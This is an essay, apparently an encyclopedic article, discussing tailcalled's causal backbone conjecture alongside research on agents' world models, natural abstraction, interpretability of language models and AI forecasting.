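To find P, one offers the agent a choice between two goals, one requiring the transition to happen at most k times in a series of attempts and the other requiring it to happen more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals shows roughly what probability it assigns to the transition, and because the agent is competent, that probability is close to the true one. Richens and colleagues proved that agents with only immediate goals do not need such a model.

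The bound is weak for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.001, it can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that considers the transition impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that limited agents need only learn the more common transitions. This is awkward for tailcalled, who thinks rare events can move the most resources.

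Two extensions make the assumptions more realistic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that randomise and see only part of their environment, and also shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of tests. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. What an agent must know therefore depends on the tests, and those in the 2025 proof cover every transition, important or not.

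Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that real agents aren't uniformly competent. They prove that for any failure rate δ below 1, an agent that is not optimal and acts only on its goal and the current state fails more often than that on some long enough goal. They prefer to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They argue that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of everything irrelevant to its task, because success often depends on a few steps, such as logging in to a website. This supports tailcalled's view that most complexity is safe to ignore, but it doesn't support ranking causes by their resources, since logging in uses almost none.

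A theory about survival may also be wrong to start from many goals, since natural selection and the market each apply something closer to a single test. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an optimal policy for one goal reveals about an environment when every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. With n states and m actions, it reveals exactly n log₂ m bits. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. A single goal in a stable environment therefore requires only a very partial model, though agents in a changing world may need more.

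None of these theorems shows that an agent must model the whole top of the backbone. An agent would have to do so only if shifts that start anywhere at the top reached it, changed what its usual signals mean, and called for a different response. Tailcalled's premise that everything is connected implies only the first condition.

### The exchange with Stephen Fowler

In September 2024 tailcalled suggested a use for the backbone in AI safety, in reply to Fowler's *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*. The problem, posed by Yudkowsky, is how to get an AI to do something modest that takes extreme intelligence, such as making two strawberries identical down to their cells, without disruptive side effects. Fowler proposed limiting how much the AI may change the rate at which its surroundings produce entropy, compared with doing nothing. He conjectured that useful work needs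 a much smaller entropy budget than a catastrophe does.

Tailcalled answered that the main difficulty with any such comparison is chaos. When a robot moves its arm, it disturbs the air, which may change the weather some weeks later. The worlds with and without the movement then differ in countless details, although the robot has done nothing important. Tailcalled proposed that an AI should learn the causal backbone instead of computing counterfactuals. They were open to measuring the backbone by entropy production, but saw limited agency as less about minimising impact than about directing the backbone's free energy into new entropy-producing channels.

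Fowler replied that a reasonable approximation of the counterfactual would be enough. This seems right for his measure, since chaos can change the date of a storm without much changing a region's average entropy production. However, ranking causes by entropy production overlooks leverage, just as ranking them by energy does. A power station produces far more entropy than the official who can order it to close.

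Fowler agreed that the usual picture of agents is seriously flawed because it leaves out physical resources. But he doubted that a "causal backbone" captures a real division in nature, because of difficulties with the physical status of causation, citing the philosopher Jenann Ismael. Ismael notes in *Causation in a Physical World* that causal models are common in sciences such as microbiology. Physics is a harder case, because its basic laws relate the state of the world at one time to its state at another without labelling anything a cause. Bertrand Russell concluded that physics could do without causes, and Nancy Cartwright replied in 1979 that people need them to decide how to act.

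Cartwright's reply is enough for the practical side of the conjecture. A baker can use the fact that droughts raise the price of flour whether or not causes are part of basic physics. Richens and Everitt likewise define causes by what would change if someone intervened. But tailcalled can't easily adopt that definition, because it relies on counterfactuals, which tailcalled wanted the AI to avoid. Finding out which entities can shift a flow of energy requires asking what would otherwise have happened, even though measuring the flow does not.

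## Abstraction, resource flows and AI world models

An agent that can't model everything has to summarise, and the conjecture implies a particular way of doing so. The main alternative on LessWrong is natural abstraction, John Wentworth's idea that many different minds will settle on the same high-level summaries of the world. Wentworth starts from the information that stays relevant far away. In a container of gas, collisions soon erase information about where any one molecule was, so someone across the room can use the temperature and little else. Any mind that has to predict the gas from a distance should therefore form a concept something like temperature.

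### Summaries that everyone can share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when two agents can be sure of sharing such a summary. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each latent must account for everything that connects X₁ with X₂, so that they are independent given its value, a condition Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. They proved that Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever one he uses, exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is natural. For two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium, temperature is natural, because it can be determined from either chunk and the chunks are independent given its value.

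The proof relies on X₁ and X₂ being independent given Bob's latent. That latent must therefore determine anything they have in common, including Alice's latent. In the other direction, Bob can choose X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, so it satisfies redundancy.

The theorem tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure with KL divergence. This is the average number of extra bits an agent needs to record what happens if it uses the wrong probabilities Q instead of the right ones P:

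D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

Tailcalled holds that measures like this define the wrong kind of approximation. The objection makes sense if magnitude matters. Suppose a factory has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year and its owner believes the chance is one in 2,000. The KL divergence is about 0.0003 bits, the same as for believing that a fair coin lands heads 51% of the time. If the factory is worth 100 million, the first mistake understates the expected loss by 50,000, while the second misprices a bet that pays 100 on heads by 1. KL divergence is infinite if the owner thinks a fire is impossible, so it does heavily penalize one kind of mistake about rare events, but it doesn't take the factory's value into account.

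### Following the money instead

Tailcalled would start with the largest things and trace how they split into smaller ones. *Rationalist Gnosticism* (Tailcalled, 2024) names the opposite habit after the Gnostics, an early Christian sect that blamed an evil creator for the material world and sought salvation in inner enlightenment. The habit includes starting from common or informative factors instead of powerful ones, and treating a large object as a simplified description of many small ones. When a commenter elsewhere defended a method for finding abstract concepts, tailcalled answered that "the goal is not abstraction". Sunlight, which is central to tailcalled's picture, is among the least abstract things.

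Asked for a concrete model of this kind, tailcalled described a company's accounts. Revenue from each product flows into a product category, and the categories flow into total revenue. The total branches into profit and several groups of expenses, and each group branches into narrower ones. For example, a bicycle maker might earn 60 million from city bikes, 25 million from racing bikes and 15 million from repairs. Of the 100 million, 40 million goes on wages, 37 million on materials and 15 million on everything else, which leaves a profit of 8 million. If revenue is the same the next year but profit falls to 2 million, expenses must have risen by 6 million. If materials have risen by that amount, one can ignore wages and look inside materials, where most of the rise may turn out to be aluminium.

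This works because money, unlike information, doesn't multiply when it is passed on. A memo sent to ten departments reaches each one whole, but a budget of 10 million split among them gives each a million on average. Each branch's budget therefore limits the budgets of the branches below it. The accounts don't capture leverage, though, and neither does a ranking by energy. For example, a buyer who signed a bad aluminium contract appears in the accounts only as one ordinary salary.

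Total revenue is the centre of the company model, but it isn't a natural latent across the three products. You can't infer the total from sales of racing bikes alone, so redundancy fails. Mediation also fails, because the three revenues become dependent given their sum, even if they are otherwise independent. If the total is 100 million and city bikes bring in 60 million, the other two products must together bring in 40 million.

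Let X₁ be the full list of revenues and X₂ the full list of expenses plus profit. Each list adds up to the total, so each determines it. If the managers set budgets by looking only at the total, the two lists are also independent given that total, which makes the total an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that exact natural latents always arise from a constraint that both sides must satisfy. Conserved quantities supply such constraints, so the resource-flow and natural-latent accounts of abstraction should agree wherever a resource passes through a bottleneck and what happens beyond it depends only on how much arrives. In practice the agreement would be rough, since racing bikes need different materials from city bikes and expenses therefore also depend on which bikes sell.

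Natural abstraction and tailcalled's conjecture give different results for things that are widespread but small, or large but local. The company's logo is on every invoice, so it can be learned from any one of them and is a natural latent over the invoice headings. Tailcalled would leave it out because almost no money depends on it. If one customer buys half the city bikes, that customer's finances matter a great deal to the company, but they may show up in only one account until the orders stop, so they fail redundancy across the accounts. A defender of natural abstraction could answer that something so large seldom stays in one place, since its loss would soon affect wages and materials too. That seems right, and if everything is tightly connected to the top of the backbone, as tailcalled claims, the top should be easier than most things to detect from anywhere. But redundancy requires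 much more than a connection. The price of flour, for example, may respond to the oil market without showing the state of Saudi Aramco.

Tailcalled doesn't think resource flows explain everything, and is more confident that the world has a branching structure that starts from the sun, in which things erode, split and accumulate. In one of their examples, a person who invites a friend to dinner should understand the food as sunlight they are sharing. A commenter asked why the sun was the right cause to pick, rather than fossil fuels, the Big Bang, human civilisation or the restaurant's tasty food. Tailcalled replied that the first three are not what one offers the friend, and that taste is superficial. But nobody offers a friend the sun either. The sun's output is also nearly constant from year to year, so it can explain why resources exist but not the sudden shifts in them that, under the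 conjecture, ruin the unprepared.

### Looking for kings inside a network

In September 2024 tailcalled applied this view to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input). In tailcalled's view, kings exist because of the contact between farmers and bandits, so it is perverse to explain a king by his molecules, and equally perverse to explain a network by its weights. Tailcalled called the study of weights and activations "pretty doomed" because things in the world leave imprints on a network during training, and nothing makes these imprints gather in one place. They preferred to ask how the training data shaped the network, or how different companies' training methods affect their models' behaviour.

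Tailcalled partly blames next-token prediction, in which a language model learns to guess the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. They said this assumes that the past determines the future, whereas really "the greater determines the lesser". As a claim about what such a model can represent, this is too strong. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it, whatever caused the text. This holds even if a single hidden cause lies behind every word, and inferring that cause would help predict the text. The complaint works better as one about emphasis, because training rewards each correctly predicted word equally, whether it describes a major event or a minor one.

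A commenter asked how tailcalled's view fitted with the abstract features that Anthropic had found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers find such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first one's activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. Tailcalled answered that these are features of words and text, which differ from features of reality. The commenter replied that the model is trained to predict text, and that removing a gender feature from a small model had changed the probabilities of pronouns. Tailcalled accepted that a larger model, GPT-4o, has information linking gender to the different sizes of egg and sperm, since it can explain the link, but thought this information was probably not in the weights or activations. Taken literally, this is hard to understand, because a network answering from memory can draw only on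 its weights, its activations and the prompt. Tailcalled's explanation elsewhere in the discussion makes more sense. It is that many independent traces of a thing together connect the network to it, without the network containing any simple representation of the thing.

Another reply gave a reason to expect one. If farmer-bandit conflict matters in some situations and not in others, a network benefits from detecting which kind of situation it is in. Many later inferences depend on the answer, and there will be some pressure for them all to use the same detector instead of many incomplete copies. The commenter granted that this argument covers activations and not weights. Tailcalled responded by distinguishing four things that one might mean by a representation of kings:

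- **The root cause of kings**, such as conflict between farmers and bandits. Language models may represent such conflicts, but probably as disconnected events from which they couldn't derive kings.
- **The whole of kings**, including their effect on the kingdom. Tailcalled said language models "absolutely do not" represent this, because they have only seen scattered pieces of it.
- **The material king**, down to his molecules. Tailcalled thought it dubious that models represent this, since descriptions of it are spread over many words.
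- **Symbols for kings**, such as the word "king". Models will no doubt represent these.

The commenter asked whether humans represent the whole of kings. Tailcalled said that "rationalist-empiricists" don't, referring to *The causal backbone conjecture*, and that perhaps most people don't, though it isn't hard to learn. This is a difficulty for the conjecture, because if most people get by without such a model, either survival doesn't require it or the harm from lacking it is delayed.

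Other commenters questioned whether interpretability is doomed just because concepts are scattered across a network's weights. One said that researchers would then need a better way to describe the weights, and another pointed out that neuroscientists learn about brains even though thoughts are not in single cells. Tailcalled accepted that one could find many facts this way but didn't expect them to be relevant to anything that matters, and was pessimistic about neuroscience too. When someone compared the field to early microscopy, Tailcalled replied that cells matter because they multiply, as when a little mould turns food into more mould. They doubted that interpretability was finding anything with that kind of influence.

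A commenter also mentioned *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Eric Michaud and colleagues. The paper sorted text by its effects on a network's weights, an idea tailcalled had raised but thought would take too much computation. Its hypothesis is that networks learn discrete skills in order of how often they are useful. If so, training favours what is common over what is large, as tailcalled would expect.

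### What trained models have learned

Tailcalled described a small experiment of their own in *tailcalled's shortform*, a page of brief posts. Each layer of a language model adds a list of numbers to a running total. Tailcalled recorded these additions while the model Llama-8b continued the phrase "I believe the meaning of life is", then broke them down into separate directions and ranked the directions by size. Two were much larger than all the others. Keeping only the largest few hundred directions didn't preserve the model's behaviour. Its probability of producing the same text was low and erratic with the largest 300 or so and didn't recover fully until tailcalled kept 1,886 of a possible 4,096. Removing one direction at a time showed that larger ones tended to matter more, with exceptions. These results fit the idea that traces are scattered, but they also mean that size is a poor guide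 to what one can leave out of a network. The test was informal and used only a few prompts, and a bug left part of the additions out of at least the first analysis.

The clearest evidence that accurate prediction can miss an underlying cause comes from simulated planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million sequences of planets' positions as they orbited their suns. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet and looked for the formula that best described its answers. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The researchers found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems,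 and every formula left out one of the two masses. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time.

This supports tailcalled's suspicion that prediction alone doesn't lead a model to what governs a system. It doesn't support information overload as the explanation, because the simulated data had no equivalent of the scratches on tailcalled's cubes. In a related test with the board game Othello, models often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board had the same legal moves as the real one. The models had kept only enough information for the next move, so they had too little information rather than too much.

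Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, then showed that changes to the training can fix the failure with planets. They had the model predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to the past positions so that its errors didn't build up. With these two changes, the model fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted its attention to the immediate past, it learned Newtonian forces. Tailcalled had suspected that models need an explicit bias toward large things. These results show that a bias can help, but none of the three changes concerns size. The restriction on attention is a bigger problem for tailcalled, because it builds in exactly the assumption they criticise, that each moment determines the next.

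Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 comes closer to the problem of the cubes. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict a compressed description of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. It can therefore disregard details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flutter of leaves. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, a version of it planned how robot arms should pick up and place objects in two laboratories that were new to it. So a model can learn enough about objects to move them without any measure of their mass or energy. But this kind of training doesn't specifically exclude predictable but trivial details, such as scratches.

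In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published after the 2024 debate, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how a Claude model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is evidence against the claim that imprints have no reason to be concentrated anywhere in the activations, although the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tailcalled could still say that the model has the symbol for Texas and not the whole of Texas. Tailcalled's doubts about the usefulness of interpretability have more support. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that sparse autoencoders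 were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple weighted sum of activations. But the weighted sum also uses the network's internal state, so the result is evidence against sparse autoencoders and not against examining a network's internals.

Forecasting contests test knowledge of the world more directly. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). It was the first time an AI had won the contest, which is also open to people. Questions in such contests are often about elections, markets and wars, so a system that knew nothing about powerful governments and companies would be unlikely to win. However, the organisers choose the questions, so the systems don't have to decide what is worth watching. Metaculus also scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given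 to what happened, which, like KL divergence, doesn't depend on how much was at stake.

Judging what matters seems harder for current models. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that they struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. That resembles information overload, though a finding can be important to a reader without being large in tailcalled's sense.

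### Tailcalled's forecast about AI

In the same shortform, tailcalled posted a list of predictions that included a golden age, a return to farming and handicrafts, and the abandonment of AI "due to bad karma". Asked by a reader about the AI prediction, tailcalled explained that people would still use AI, but basically as a more flexible interface to text. Its abilities would be a bag of heuristics and would lag on more important matters, because people who knew better would decline to give it more. Tailcalled declined to attach probabilities to the predictions or make them precise enough to score.

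By late 2026 AI had gone well beyond this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). People had not abandoned AI either, and OpenAI alone counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Tailcalled has used Anthropic's Fable for experiments in set theory and called it "very good at mathematics". The forecast had no deadline, so it could still come true, but the part about weighty matters already looks wrong.

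Tailcalled later lost confidence in the list, writing that things could go many other ways and that it was probably safer to say the rationalists' predictions were all wrong than that any particular one of tailcalled's was right. It is unclear whether the forecast is related to the causal backbone. One commenter guessed that the predictions came from tailcalled's ideas about energy flowing from the sun, but tailcalled gave no such derivation, and the conjecture includes no prediction about how capable AI will become.
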